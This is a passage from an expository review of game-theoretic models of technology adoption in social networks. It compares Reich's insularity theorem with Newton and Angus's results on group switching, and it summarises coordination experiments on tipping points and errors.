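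Most pairs of networks differ in many places at once, so Reich needs a rule for when one is less insular than another. The rule considers changes in which one person's links become more concentrated on a narrow set that includes that person, while another person's links become less concentrated on a wider set that contains the narrow one. Reich calls such a change a local increase in insularity if the first person ends up with at least as large a share of links in the narrow set as the second has in the wider set. A network is less insular than another if moving to it from the other involves no such increase anywhere.

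In the example, moving from the looser network to the insular one raises the share of person 3's links that go to persons 1 to 4 from 5/8 to 3/4, and lowers the share of person 5's links that go to persons 1 to 5 from 3/8 to 1/4. That is a local increase in insularity. Moving the other way produces no such increase, so the looser network is less insular.

Reich checks that the rule agrees with intuition in simpler cases. A network becomes less insular when it is blended with one in which everyone is equally linked. It also becomes less insular when people divide their time more evenly among their contacts, as when someone who spends half the working day with two of ten colleagues starts to see more of the other eight.

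Many networks can't be ranked by insularity. Suppose two separate groups of four gain a link between them, but person 4 loses the links to persons 1 and 2. The new link makes one part of the network less insular, but the lost links leave person 2's links more concentrated on person 1. Neither the original network nor the new one is then less insular than the other.

Under Reich's main theorem, any two networks that the rule can rank, with the same people and the same list of groups, have a turning point μ between 0 and 1. The less insular network has at least as many adopters if the technology's Q is below μ, and the more insular network has at least as many if Q is μ or more. In the eight-person example, μ is 5/8.

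The odd-looking rule comes from the proof. Suppose the theorem failed. Then the looser network would have more adopters at some threshold, and the insular one would have more at a lower threshold. At the higher threshold, some group would adopt in the looser network but not in the insular one, so at least one member, say Ann, must have a larger share of her links to adopters (counting her own group) in the looser network. The same reasoning at the lower threshold gives someone, say Ben, whose share of links to adopters is smaller in the looser network. Ben's set of adopters contains Ann's, because a lower threshold brings in more people. Moving to the looser network therefore raises Ann's share in the narrower set and lowers Ben's in the wider one, leaving Ann's share above Ben's. This is a local increase in insularity, which a less insular network can't have.

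Reich's definition thus excludes exactly the changes that could break the result, which makes the theorem less surprising than it first looks. The theorem is still informative because the definition covers many natural comparisons. Besides comparing the number of adopters, the proof shows that, at any given threshold, everyone who adopts in the network with fewer adopters also adopts in the other.

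### Where the result stops

The theorem keeps the list of groups fixed while the links change. In practice, people who see mostly one another may also find it easier to decide together. Reich notes that a more insular society would then also have more joint decisions. More joint decisions never reduce adoption in this model, so the advantage of loose ties for low-threshold technologies could shrink or disappear.

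Reich first assumes that everybody has the same threshold. An extension adds a personal amount to each person's threshold, the same for every technology, and the theorem still holds if these amounts are small enough. It can fail only if one person's amount exceeds another's by more than the gap between the two technologies that break the pattern. If half the population needs nearly all its contacts to adopt first and the other half needs hardly any, the same technology spreads group by group in the first half and person by person in the second, and there may be no single turning point.

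In an earlier version of the work, *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, Reich (2016) looks at one link at a time. The tie between any two people in a network is strong if it connects them within an already highly cohesive group, and otherwise weak. Strengthening a strong tie reduces the adoption of low-threshold technologies and increases the adoption of high-threshold ones, while strengthening a weak tie does the opposite. In Reich's simulations, where chance determined who could decide together, the best network for adoption changed from dispersed contacts to increasingly cohesive groups as the threshold rose.

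Reich suggests that differences in how cohesive networks are may explain why messaging apps caught on unevenly. In 2013, 23% of smartphone users in the United States and 30% in the United Kingdom used instant messaging, against 78% in Mexico, 76% in Singapore and 83% in Spain. Messaging apps have a high threshold, and the research that Reich cites describes contacts as dispersed in the United States and the United Kingdom and cohesive in Mexico. The figures fit this explanation, but there are too few countries to separate the effect of cohesion from other differences, such as what phone companies charged for text messages.

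Newton and Angus reach a related result for games in which the better option is not the risk-dominant one, so its threshold is above one half. In a population of densely linked cliques with few links between them, for some payoffs, medium-sized cliques use the better option in the long run and large ones use the safer option. A clique small enough to act as a coalition can agree on the better option, while a larger one depends on mistakes, which favour the safer one. Newton and Angus see this as a reason for large organisations to work in small teams.

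### Choosing markets and bringing people together

Reich uses the theorem to advise firms on where to launch a product. If it is useful even when few of a user's contacts have it, they should launch where ties are loose. If nearly all of them must have it, they should launch where people are insular. Reich gives the example of Facebook, which needed many of a user's contacts to join and opened first to students at certain universities. A single launch, picked to illustrate the theory, is weak evidence for it. The advice also leaves out seeding, which is giving the product to selected people to start the spread.

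The other way to influence adoption is to change which groups can switch together. Besides the sanitation campaigns, Reich mentions family discounts on phone plans, which give relatives a reason to discuss switching. Governments sometimes do the opposite by banning gatherings or online communication during protests. In 1830s England, officials complained that local beer houses had increased participation in protests by giving villagers a place to agree to join.

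Reich leaves open where such efforts work best, because insular groups gain more from adopting together but pass the technology on to fewer outsiders. The eight-person networks show this trade-off if nobody can decide together until an organiser holds a meeting. At Q = 3/10, one meeting of four people leads all eight to adopt in the looser network, but the insular one needs a second meeting for the other four. At Q = 7/10, two meetings of four lead everybody to adopt in the insular network. In the looser one, neither meeting leads anyone to adopt, and the organiser would have to bring people from both groups of four to the same meeting.

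### Adding up individual incentives

People who decide alone can also spread a technology through a network if they occasionally make mistakes. Newton and Sercombe call this second force potential maximisation and compare it with collective agency under different payoffs and on different networks. A potential is a number for each state of the population. When one player switches, that number changes by exactly what the player gains or loses.

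The potential in the basic game is the sum of α for every link between two A users, 1 for every link between two B users, and 0 for every mismatched link. Best responses never lower it, so people who decide alone lower it only by mistake. The potential is highest when everyone uses A, but it also has a local maximum when everyone uses B, and individuals can leave that state only by mistake.

A coalition may choose a switch that lowers the potential, because its members' combined payoff can still rise. Suppose everyone uses B, and a group with e links among its members and x links to outsiders switches to the other technology. The potential changes by (α − 1)e − x, while the members' combined payoff changes by 2(α − 1)e − x. The two differ because the potential counts each link inside the group once, but the people at both ends receive a payoff from it. The table compares the two changes for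 groups from earlier sections.

| Group leaving all-B | Inside links (e) | Outside links (x) | All members agree from | Potential does not fall from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of four on the lattice | 4 | 8 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
| Circle of five | 10 | 5 | α = 1.25 | α = 1.5 |
| Ann, Ben and Cat | 3 | 2 | α = 2 | α = 1.67 |

Newton and Angus point out the first case in a footnote. On the lattice, groups of four start the change when α is between 2 and 3, even though the change lowers the potential.

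The third case goes the other way, because Ann has two contacts outside the group. At α = 1.7 the move raises the potential, but Ann would drop from 4 to 3.4 and refuse. If mistakes put all three on A, they would stay there. Ann would gain from a joint return to B, but Ben and Cat would each fall from 3.4 to 2 and refuse. When all the members of a group have the same share s/d of their neighbours inside it, they agree to switch once s/d reaches 1/α, but the switch raises the potential only if s/d exceeds 2/(1 + α), which is always higher. Collective agency can therefore move groups like these even when the switch lowers the potential, but a single member with many outside contacts can block a switch that raises it.

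Newton and Sercombe connect each force to a property of the network. Collective agency is linked to cohesion because, starting from a state where everyone uses B, a group can switch together exactly when it is 1/α-cohesive. Cohesion lets a group of friends bring in a technology as well as keep one out.

Potential maximisation is linked to close-knittedness, a property that Young introduced in later work on the spread of innovations. *On the existence of highly organized communities in networks of locally interacting agents* (2023) defines it using a ratio for each part of a group, including the whole. The ratio is the number of links between members of that part and members of the group, counting each link once, divided by the sum of the neighbour counts of everyone in that part. A group is r-close-knit if this ratio is at least r for every part. For the whole group the ratio is e/(2e + x),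 where e is the number of links within the group and x is the number of links to people outside it, so r can't exceed one half.

Suppose a group uses A while everyone outside uses B, and part of the group goes back to B. If that part has L links into the group and D neighbours in total, the potential changes by D − (1 + α)L, which is never positive when L/D is at least 1/(1 + α). Every part of a 1/(1 + α)-close-knit group meets this condition, so no combination of returns to B can raise the potential.

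This matters most when mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as under the logit rule. A population then spends most of its time in states with a high potential. A close-knit group ends up on A most of the time, even if nobody outside it ever adopts, provided its ratios are strictly above 1/(1 + α). If everyone belongs to such a group of limited size, the wait depends on the size of the groups, not the size of the population. Young proved that the innovation eventually reaches everybody in families of networks where, for every r below one half, such groups exist with a size limit that doesn't grow with the network. Newton and Angus credit Young with bounds on the waiting time when the rate of mistakes is fixed.

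Rings and lattices qualify. On the lattice with four neighbours each, a square block with h players on a side has a lowest ratio of (h − 1)/(2h). To meet the condition, the block has to be at least 3 by 3 at α = 2, 5 by 5 at α = 1.5, and 21 by 21, or 441 people, at α = 1.1. Networks in which everybody is linked do not qualify, because a group of any fixed size contains a smaller share of its members' links as the population grows. Large random networks do not qualify either.

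The 441 people never have to meet or agree on anything, whereas a coalition of that size is hardly plausible. Such a coalition would not help at α = 1.1 because that is below the lattice's upper turning value of 2. When A is only slightly better, the change on the lattice can start only through individuals' mistakes.

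## Whether the old technology also depends on its users

Reich proves that letting more people decide together never reduces adoption, while Newton and Angus prove that it can delay the new technology by orders of magnitude. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about the old technology, B. In the basic game, B is worth more to a player when more of their neighbours use it, whereas in Reich's model it is worth the same however many people use it.

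In practice, an old technology may or may not depend on its users. One of Newton and Angus's examples is the choice between a paper diary and calendar software linked to a firm's email. The software is most useful when colleagues use it too, but a paper diary works just as well when nobody else in the building has one. An old messaging app, by contrast, loses its value as its users leave.

### What company is worth on the way back

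Newton and Angus's working paper also considers a game in which B pays 1 per neighbour whatever the neighbour uses.

| | Other player on A | Other player on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player on A** | α, α | 0, 1 |
| **Player on B** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player with d neighbours, m of whom use A, earns αm by using A and d by using B. A is worth choosing when m/d is at least 1/α, so this "fixed-B" game is a case of Reich's model with Q = 1/α.

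The 2-by-2 block of adopters on the square lattice shows the difference. Each member has two neighbours in the block and two outside it who use B. The table uses α = 1.1 for the basic game and α = 2.1 for the fixed-B game, so in both games a member earns 0.2 more by staying than by leaving on its own.

| | Stays on A | Returns alone | Returns with one neighbour | All four return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
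| Basic game | 2.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed-B game | 4.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the basic game, each neighbour who switches along with a player adds 1 to the player's payoff from returning to the old technology. In the fixed-B game, these neighbours add nothing, so anyone who would return with a group would also return alone. Newton and Angus conclude that groups never have a conservative effect in this game, even though players still make mistakes.

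The difference is easy to miss because it disappears when people decide alone. An individual in the basic game compares αm with d − m, so only the gap between them matters. A modeller can therefore subtract the payoff from B from both payoffs, which sets B's to zero, and get the same choices. Reich does this. When groups move together, this simplification can change their choices, because the payoff from B then depends on who else is moving.

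Reich proves that letting more groups decide together never reduces adoption. The people who never adopt form a set in which every group that can decide together has a member with too many links to the rest of the set to switch. If some groups can no longer decide together, this is still true of the others, so nobody in the set adopts then either.

None of this makes A's early clusters more stable in the fixed-B game. An adopter needs a share 1/α of their neighbours on A to stay, compared with 1/(1 + α) in the basic game. Groups have fewer clusters to break up partly because individuals have already left them. At α = 1.1, adopters in a 2-by-2 block in the fixed-B game switch back to B individually.

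### Adoptions that began by mistake

Reich's players also make no mistakes, and this alone would be enough to prevent the slowdown. If a population in the basic game starts entirely on B and people move to A only when it benefits them, alone or in groups, nobody ever goes back to B.

To see why, suppose a group of adopters considers returning to B, and no one in it adopted before Ann. Say m₀ of her d neighbours were already on A just before she switched. They adopted before her, so they are not in the group and would stay on A. She could therefore earn at most d − m₀ on B. She earned exactly that before she adopted, and adopting did not leave her worse off. Since then, her neighbours have only switched from B to A, so she still earns at least d − m₀ and has nothing to gain by returning. If she drops out of the group, the same argument applies to the earliest adopter who remains.

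The slowdown therefore occurs only if B depends on its users and the adopters started for some reason other than their own immediate gain.

| | No mistakes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **B is worth the same regardless** | Groups never reduce adoption | Groups never slow the change by an order of magnitude |
| **B is worth more with more users** | Groups never reduce adoption | Groups can slow the change by orders of magnitude |

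A firm that gives its product to selected people also creates adopters who did not start for their own gain. If they are permanently committed to it, the argument about Ann still holds. If they are free to drop it when the trial ends, a few of them may agree to switch back to the old technology together, and then Newton and Angus's model applies.

Another difference is that Reich counts how many people have adopted when the process stops, while Newton and Angus measure how long it takes for everyone to adopt. On the lattice at α = 1.1, a population that starts on B and makes no mistakes stays on B with or without groups of four, so a count of final adopters would not show the slowdown, which appears only in the time spent waiting for mistakes.

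The two models agree on the question closest to Reich's, because larger coalitions never shrink the set of states from which A can take over without further mistakes. The same is true for B as long as all-B remains stable, so the wait can still lengthen.

### Partly compatible technologies

Most competing technologies work together to some extent. If a mismatch gives both sides a payoff of c, the game is equivalent to the basic game with an advantage of (α − c)/(1 − c), as shown in the opening section. A player who returns to the old technology then gains only 1 − c when a neighbour returns too, because the player already gets c from a neighbour who stays on A.

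The lattice has turning values of 1.5 and 2, so a fairly modest degree of compatibility can change the effect of groups. In the table, the new technology is 40% better than the old one and groups have up to four members.

| Payoff from a mismatch (c) | Effective advantage | Wait with individuals only | Wait with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | grows like 1/ε² | grows like 1/ε³ |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | grows like 1/ε² | grows like 1/ε² |
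| 0.6 | 2.0 | grows like 1/ε² | does not grow |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | grows like 1/ε | does not grow |

The original payoffs give the same result. At c = 0.6, four players who form a square and switch together get 1.4 from each of two neighbours and 0.6 from each of the other two. Each player's total is 4, the same as on B, so they are just willing to switch.

Compatibility starts to affect the order of the wait at a much lower level of c when people can act in groups. When people act individually, the order doesn't change until c passes 0.8. With groups, it changes at 0.2, where pairs of adopters no longer gain by returning to the old technology, and again at 0.6.

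For other values of α, groups stop slowing the change at c = 3 − 2α and start it without mistakes at c = 2 − α. When A is 10% better, these thresholds are 0.8 and 0.9. A regulator who wants groups to help a slightly better product spread would have to make the two products almost fully compatible, at least on this network.

Compatibility can also favour one side. A new word processor may open old files while the old one can't open new files. Let g be what an A user gets from a neighbour on B, and h what a B user gets from a neighbour on A. A player with m neighbours on A then prefers A when

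αm + g(d − m) ≥ (d − m) + hm.

For people who decide alone, this is the basic game with an advantage of (α − h)/(1 − g). The table shows how much the direction matters when α is 1.4.

| Who benefits from compatibility | g | h | Effective advantage for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A users only | 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| B users only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

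When only B users benefit, people have less reason to move, because they can enjoy their neighbours' new technology without adopting it. Adopters are also less likely to go back as a group, since each gains only 1 − h from another's return. Most real cases probably lie between Newton and Angus's assumption and Reich's, that is, between h = 0 in the basic game and h = 1 in the fixed-B game.

### When the better technology is the riskier one

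An effective advantage below 1 makes B the risk-dominant option, even though everyone would be better off if all used A. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) explains this conflict, in which people earn more by coordinating on one option but risk less by choosing the other. In the fixed-B game, it occurs whenever α is between 1 and 2. A neighbour who is equally likely to use either technology is worth α/2 to an A user and 1 to a B user.

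With ten players who are all linked and α = 1.7, individuals in the basic game need four mistakes to leave all-B and six to leave all-A. In the fixed-B game, they need six to leave all-B and four to leave all-A. Everyone on B earns 9 in that game, and five matches on A pay only 8.5, so a B user joins A only when six others have. An A user leaves once four others have left, because only five matches remain. Individuals who rarely make mistakes therefore spend nearly all their time on B in the fixed-B game.

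Groups can reverse this because, in the fixed-B game, they make it easier to move to A but not to return to B. When four people switch to A together, each has the other three as partners, so three mistakes are enough to get them to move. Returning to B still takes four mistakes, however large the groups are. With groups of up to four, the population therefore spends most of its time on A.

Here the two forces that Newton and Sercombe compare, individual incentives and group moves, favor different technologies. The potential, which adds up individual incentives, is 1 for each link between B users, α − 1 for each link between A users and 0 for each mismatch. With α below 2, it is highest when everyone uses B. But a group leaving all-B faces the same test as in the basic game, so a cohesive group can still move to A.

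People can also reach the better option without any agreement. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) contrasts best responses, which favour the risk-dominant option, with imitation, where people copy whoever is doing best and the better option can win. Robson and Vega-Redondo showed this in 1996 for players matched at random. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed in 2008 that only the better option can spread this way from a small group of adopters on some networks.

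### Cliques of different sizes

In the fixed-B game, parts of a population can settle permanently on different technologies. In a working paper, Newton and Angus study a network of cliques in which each person is linked to everyone else in their own clique and to one person outside it. A member of a clique of n people therefore has n neighbours, so B always gives them a payoff of n.

Suppose α = 4/3 and groups can have up to eight members. A is then worth choosing only if at least three quarters of a member's neighbours use it. The table shows how many mistakes a clique needs to leave each technology.

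| Clique size | Outside contacts on A: to leave A | Outside contacts on A: to leave B | Outside contacts on B: to leave A | Outside contacts on B: to leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 18 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

For example, suppose each member of a clique of 20 is indifferent between A and B when 15 neighbours use A. Newton and Angus let an indifferent player switch. If everyone starts on B, including outside contacts, eight members who switch together give each other seven partners on A, so eight other members must first move to A by mistake. If the whole clique is on A and the outside contacts are on B, each member has 19 neighbours on A, and four mistakes are enough to reduce this to 15 and let members switch back. B is therefore much harder to leave than A.

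Without groups, B would be harder to leave in every row. A group's contribution is fixed at eight people, while the number needed grows with the clique, so a group's help is enough to tip a clique of ten towards A but not a clique of 18. The two effects roughly balance at a clique size of kα/(2 − α), where k is the size limit, which gives 16 here. This size rises to 32 at α = 1.6 and falls to about ten at α = 1.1.

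Newton and Angus prove that, in this example, cliques of 18 or more end up on B and cliques of nine or ten end up on A, whatever the cliques around them do. For sizes in between, the outcome can depend on the neighbours. For example, if all the outside contacts of a clique of 14 use the same technology, the clique ends up on that technology too.

Cliques of up to eight can act as one group, so they move to A without mistakes if no member loses by it. In a clique of three, a member whose outside contact uses B would get 2.67 from two matches on A, less than the 3 from staying on B, and so refuses to move. If the clique were already on A, that member would return to B and the other two would follow. In a clique of five, a member in the same position would get 5.33 from four matches on A, more than the 5 from B, so the clique moves to A and stays there. In a clique of four, the two payoffs are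 equal.

Newton and Angus illustrate this with part of a network. The clique of 20 uses B and the three cliques of ten use A. The clique of five uses A although it has a neighbour on B. Of the two cliques of three, one has a neighbour on B and uses B, while the other has neighbours only on A and uses A.

Adding a person to a clique can therefore lower the total payoff, even though each new member gives the others one more person to match with. If all the outside contacts use A, a clique of 17 can end up on either technology, and its members earn about 385 in total while on A. A clique of 18 settles on B and earns 324. An organisation that wants its staff to adopt something better but riskier can have teams that are too large to agree on the change or too small to resist the influence of their outside contacts.

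The split in the fixed-B game depends on groups acting together. If people decide alone, everyone using B is stable in the long run. Other theories produce lasting splits without joint decisions. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), people have the same payoffs and agree on which outcome is best, but differences in their attitudes to risk can be enough to make a divided population the only long-run outcome.

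### Technologies that suit small groups

Peski's *Small Group Coordination* (2004) had already found a similar split between small and large groups. In its model, groups of any size can agree on a switch that benefits all their members, but these agreements quickly become less likely as the group grows. When everyone is linked, small populations settle on the better option and large ones on the safer option. When contacts are scattered at random over a large population, nearly everyone ends up on the safer option, because a small group can't noticeably change how many of its members' contacts use each option.

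If one option is both better and safer, as A is in the basic game, it wins on every network where people have enough neighbours.

The conclusion changes when the two technologies connect people to different contacts. For example, A might be a general messaging service that people use with acquaintances everywhere, while B is a tool they use only within their household or team. Peski shows that B can win in this case even though it is neither better nor safer.

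In one of Peski's examples, people belong to groups of three, and the groups are arranged in a ring. Each person can use B with the two others in their group, and A with one person in each of the two neighbouring groups. A match on B gives a payoff of 1 and a match on A gives 1.98. Each person gets 3.96 if everyone uses A, almost twice the 2 they get if everyone uses B. A is also safer, because each person has two possible matches on either technology and a match on A gives more.

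If one group of three moves to B by mistake, everyone in the next group loses one of their two matches on A and is left with 1.98. They would each earn 2 by switching to B together, so they do, and then the next group does too. Three mistakes are enough to convert a ring of any length. If people could only decide alone, B would not spread, since someone who switched without their group would earn nothing.

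Group switching also makes it harder for the population to return to A. Suppose a few neighbouring groups switch back to A by mistake. Each member of the last group in the row then has one match on A, worth 1.98, and the members do better by returning to B together. If they could only switch individually, they would stay on A, because switching alone yields nothing. Peski calculates that with N groups in the ring, at least N − 2 people have to change before the population can leave B.

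This example is close to the worst case. Whatever the two networks look like, A wins if its payoff is more than twice B's and people have enough contacts. If A's contacts are scattered at random over a large population and B's are small closed groups, the threshold falls from 2 to 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37.

The limit comes from counting the mistakes each switch requires. Let α again be the payoff from a match on A when a match on B gives 1. Starting from everyone on A, small groups gain by moving to B once the share of people on A falls to 1/α, so a share 1 − 1/α of the population has to move by mistake. On the way back to A, groups don't help, because a small group has almost no effect on how many of its members' scattered contacts use A. The route with the fewest mistakes concentrates them in some groups, whose other members then follow one by one. This makes A more attractive, so the next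 groups need fewer mistakes. In total, this route requires mistakes by a share 1/(eα) of the population.

| What a match on A pays (α) | Share who must err to leave A | Share who must err to leave B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.37 | 27% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 25% |

At α = 1.2, leaving A is much easier than leaving B, so the population spends nearly all its time on B, even though everyone would earn 20% more on A. At α = 1.5, the population spends most of its time on A.

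Peski also combines the two kinds of contact in a single game, where each option has a payoff in both. An option wins in the long run if it is safer overall, safer among scattered contacts and better within small groups. If instead one option is safer among both kinds of contact but the other is better within small groups, making the small groups more important can only move the population towards the second option. This may be worse for everyone once their other contacts are counted.

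The size of the groups matters, as well as whether they are closed. If B's users belong to a few large communities, with contacts spread evenly within each one, the technology with the higher payoff prevails. No small group has enough influence on its own community to make a joint switch to B worthwhile.

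## Whether people switch together, and how many it takes

Theorists of joint switching assume that a group can agree on a switch and carry it out if all its members would gain, and that people outside the group follow once enough of their contacts have switched. Experimenters have tested versions of both assumptions, usually with students or online volunteers who earn money by matching one another's choices.

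### Talking before choosing

The smallest coalition is a pair. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players send nonbinding messages before they chose. In some treatments only one player could send a message, and in others both could.

In one type of game, one option was better for both players and the other was safer, as in the fixed-B game when α is between 1 and 2. Pairs always reached the better outcome when both players sent messages, but not always when only one did. The other type of game included a cooperative strategy that gives both players a high payoff if both use it, though each could gain by abandoning it. In that game, one-way messages raised the share of pairs that reached the better equilibrium, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

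A plausible reason for the first result is that a player who announces the risky option still doesn't know whether the listener believes the announcement. If both announce it, each has some reassurance. How far to trust an announcement also depends on the payoffs. In the basic game, a player who secretly plans to stay on the old technology wants the partner to stay too, because a match on B pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing. Saying "I'll switch" would only hurt that player, so the partner can believe the announcement. In games where the safe option pays more when the other player takes the risk, a player who plans to stay safe still gains by promising to take the risk. Agreement should therefore be easier in the basic game than in many of the games that experimenters have used.

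Larger groups find it harder to reach the better outcome without help. In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups play a "minimum effort" game, in which the lowest contribution limits what everyone earns. Groups above a certain size consistently ended up at the worse but safer outcome.

*Efficiency gains from team-based coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) reports coordination experiments with 1,101 participants, in which teams of three coordinated much more efficiently than individuals. Each team made one choice and had to match other teams, so it resembles the firms of five in Belloc and Bowles's model more than a group of friends who are one another's contacts. Groups that make a single choice speed up change only if they are not much more timid than individuals. The experiments suggest that teams are not, though they measure how well teams coordinate, not how often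 a team breaks with a convention that everyone else follows.

### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, measured how large a minority has to be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two random members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of their group or saw anything beyond their own pairing. Each group soon settled on one name.

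The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of five others.

| Committed minority | Groups | What the other members did |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 5 | 6% on average used the new name in the final round |
| 25% to 27% | 4 | Uptake reached between 72% and 100% |
| 31% | 1 | Everyone adopted the new name |

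In the groups with small minorities, a few people tried the new name but eventually went back to the old one. Two groups differed by a single confederate, and only the one with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

The two names were equally good, which corresponds to α = 1, so the adoption threshold in the basic game would be one half. A quarter was enough here because players judged the group from a short memory of their own encounters. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of 9 to 13 rounds described the players' behaviour well and correctly predicted 80% of their choices.

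Suppose each ordinary member uses whichever name came up more often in the last 12 encounters and tosses a coin after a tie. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, a run of 12 encounters includes at least seven new names about 1.4% of the time and exactly six about 4% of the time, so roughly 3.4% of the ordinary members switch. This raises the new name's share from 25% to 27.6%, which makes such runs more frequent, and the share keeps rising until nearly everyone has switched. If the minority is 20%, the process stalls with fewer than 2% of the others using the new name. In the researchers' own simulations, the threshold for large populations is 24.3%.

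The tipping share grows with the number of past interactions people remember. It is smaller when they remember fewer than five, and it stays well below half even when they remember more than 100. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal, but their data count against theories that put the tipping share at 10%, at least in this setting.

### Norms that everyone would like to leave

The names in that experiment were interchangeable, so nobody was locked in to anything worse. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, deliberately created lock-in. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", nearly all of 20 people. In each period the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every society. Then the participants' preferences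 changed, one by one and at random, until all of them preferred green. Two people who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society chose the other colour, so early movers paid the most.

If b is the gain from using one's preferred colour and p is the largest penalty, a player who looks only at the current period prefers green once the share of others on green reaches

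0.5 − 0.5 · b/p.

This is the tipping share, which corresponds to the adoption threshold 1/(1 + α). Setting the two equal gives the value of α for each treatment.

| Treatment | Tipping share | Corresponding α | Societies that moved to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 3.3 | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit | 30% | 2.3 | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 1.3 | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1.5 | 1 of 6 |

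Andreoni and colleagues model who goes first by supposing that each player has a belief, γ, about how many periods sooner the change would come if that player deviated now. The player's personal threshold is then 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p, which is lower for people who think their example matters. In the experiment, γ has an estimated mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. With these values, more than half the players are willing to go first when the tipping share is 30%. When it is 43%, only about 1% are, and the average player waits until 31% of the others have moved. The model predicts a sharp drop in successful change at a tipping share of about 35%, and its predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the table.

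The theory of coalitions assumes short-sighted players, but a positive γ means these students acted as if they were looking a little way ahead. The slowdown on the lattice might therefore be weaker among people like them.

In the last treatment in the table, perhaps the most discouraging, participants could have chosen a small penalty for mismatches, much as two firms could make their products compatible. But they set it high and raised it over time, particularly after a costly mismatch of their own. Andreoni and colleagues think participants wanted to avoid the cost of the transition.

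The experimenters also tried five ways to help societies for which the tipping share was 43%.

| What changed from the baseline | Societies that moved to green |
|---|---|
| A poll in period 14 on which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences in other societies | 4 of 6 |
| Ten people instead of 20 | 3 of 6 |
| A reward for the four people who led the way | 3 of 6 |
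| Immediate feedback on what others chose | 1 of 6 |

The poll was not binding and changed nobody's payoffs, yet it nearly solved the problem. It did so by reaching all 20 people at once, so it is evidence about a population in which everyone can confer. Theorists of coalitions assume that this cannot happen, because it makes the problem easy. In most of the societies with faster feedback, people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline, probably because they saw at once that nobody was following.

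### A committed minority and a coalition

These tipping shares don't measure the size of coalition a population needs, because the people who started these changes did not act as a coalition in Newton and Angus's sense, which never accepts a loss, however brief. Centola's confederates had no stake in the outcome and would have used the new name forever, whatever the consequences. Andreoni's instigators did have a stake, but even where the change succeeded, the large majority of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout.

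A first coalition must be larger if its members refuse to take any loss. Each member then needs a share 1/α of their links to be inside the group, which equals f/(1 − f), where f = 1/(1 + α) is the tipping share. The table applies both rules to a population of 20, all linked to one another, with the payoffs of the basic game.

| Tipping share (f) | Adopters needed before others follow | Smallest coalition that gains at once |
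|---|---|---|
| 23% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 8 | 14 |
| 43% | 9 | 16 |

The gap widens as the new technology's advantage shrinks. At a tipping share of 43%, nine people who don't mind losing money for a while could bring over the other 11, but a group that insists on gaining immediately would have to include 16 of the 20. (The ten-player example, with four mistakes against a coalition of seven, has the same gap.)

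Centola's experiment is even further from a test of coalition size. Because the two names were equally good, no group smaller than the whole population could switch without loss, and even the whole population would gain nothing. The 25% figure describes how a population responds to people who won't change their choice.

Another difference works in the opposite direction. Confederates never switch back, whereas the conservative effect arises because adopters do. The converts in Centola's unsuccessful groups returned to the old name one at a time because they could not talk to one another. Nobody measured how much faster they would have returned if pairs of them could have agreed to do so.

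### How often people err, and which way

Estimates of waiting time depend on the assumption that people rarely deviate from their best response. Lim and Neary tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (2016), with 12 sessions of 20 students who chose between two options for 200 rounds. Everyone gained by matching the others, but part of the group preferred the first option and the rest preferred the second. After each round, the students saw how many people had chosen each option. The experimenters banned talking so that coalitions could not affect the results.

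More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. The other choices were enough to move the population out of at least one stable state in every session, and the number of such moves ranged from 5 to 27.

The deviations looked systematic rather than random. In the first of the three games, when one subgroup's preferred option was everyone's best response, members of that subgroup deviated 2% of the time and the others 21%. Someone who deviated in one round did so in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for someone who had not. Some participants said afterwards that they had meant to signal their unhappiness.

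If people deviate mostly towards what they prefer, a population stuck on B should leave it sooner than the standard model implies, because everyone prefers A. A deviator who persists for about two rounds also gives a neighbour more time to make the second mistake that an adopting cluster needs. Even with both habits, two adopters could still agree to return to B, because both would gain.

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, put people in a network and found that 96% of decisions were best responses. Deviations were rarer when they meant a larger loss of payoff, which supports the logit rule used by Belloc and Bowles and by Sawa. Lim and Neary instead found that deviations depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation itself. Mäs and Nax also differ from Lim and Neary on timing, finding little evidence that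 deviations cluster in time or among neighbours. Participants in Mäs and Nax's experiment did not know the shape of the network or the other players' payoffs, so they may have had less reason to send signals.

In the network experiment, neighbours' errors did not cluster, which supports the assumption that members of a group err independently. The slowdown on the lattice depends on that assumption. But the participants could not talk to each other, and friends who meet to discuss an app might well take a risk together.

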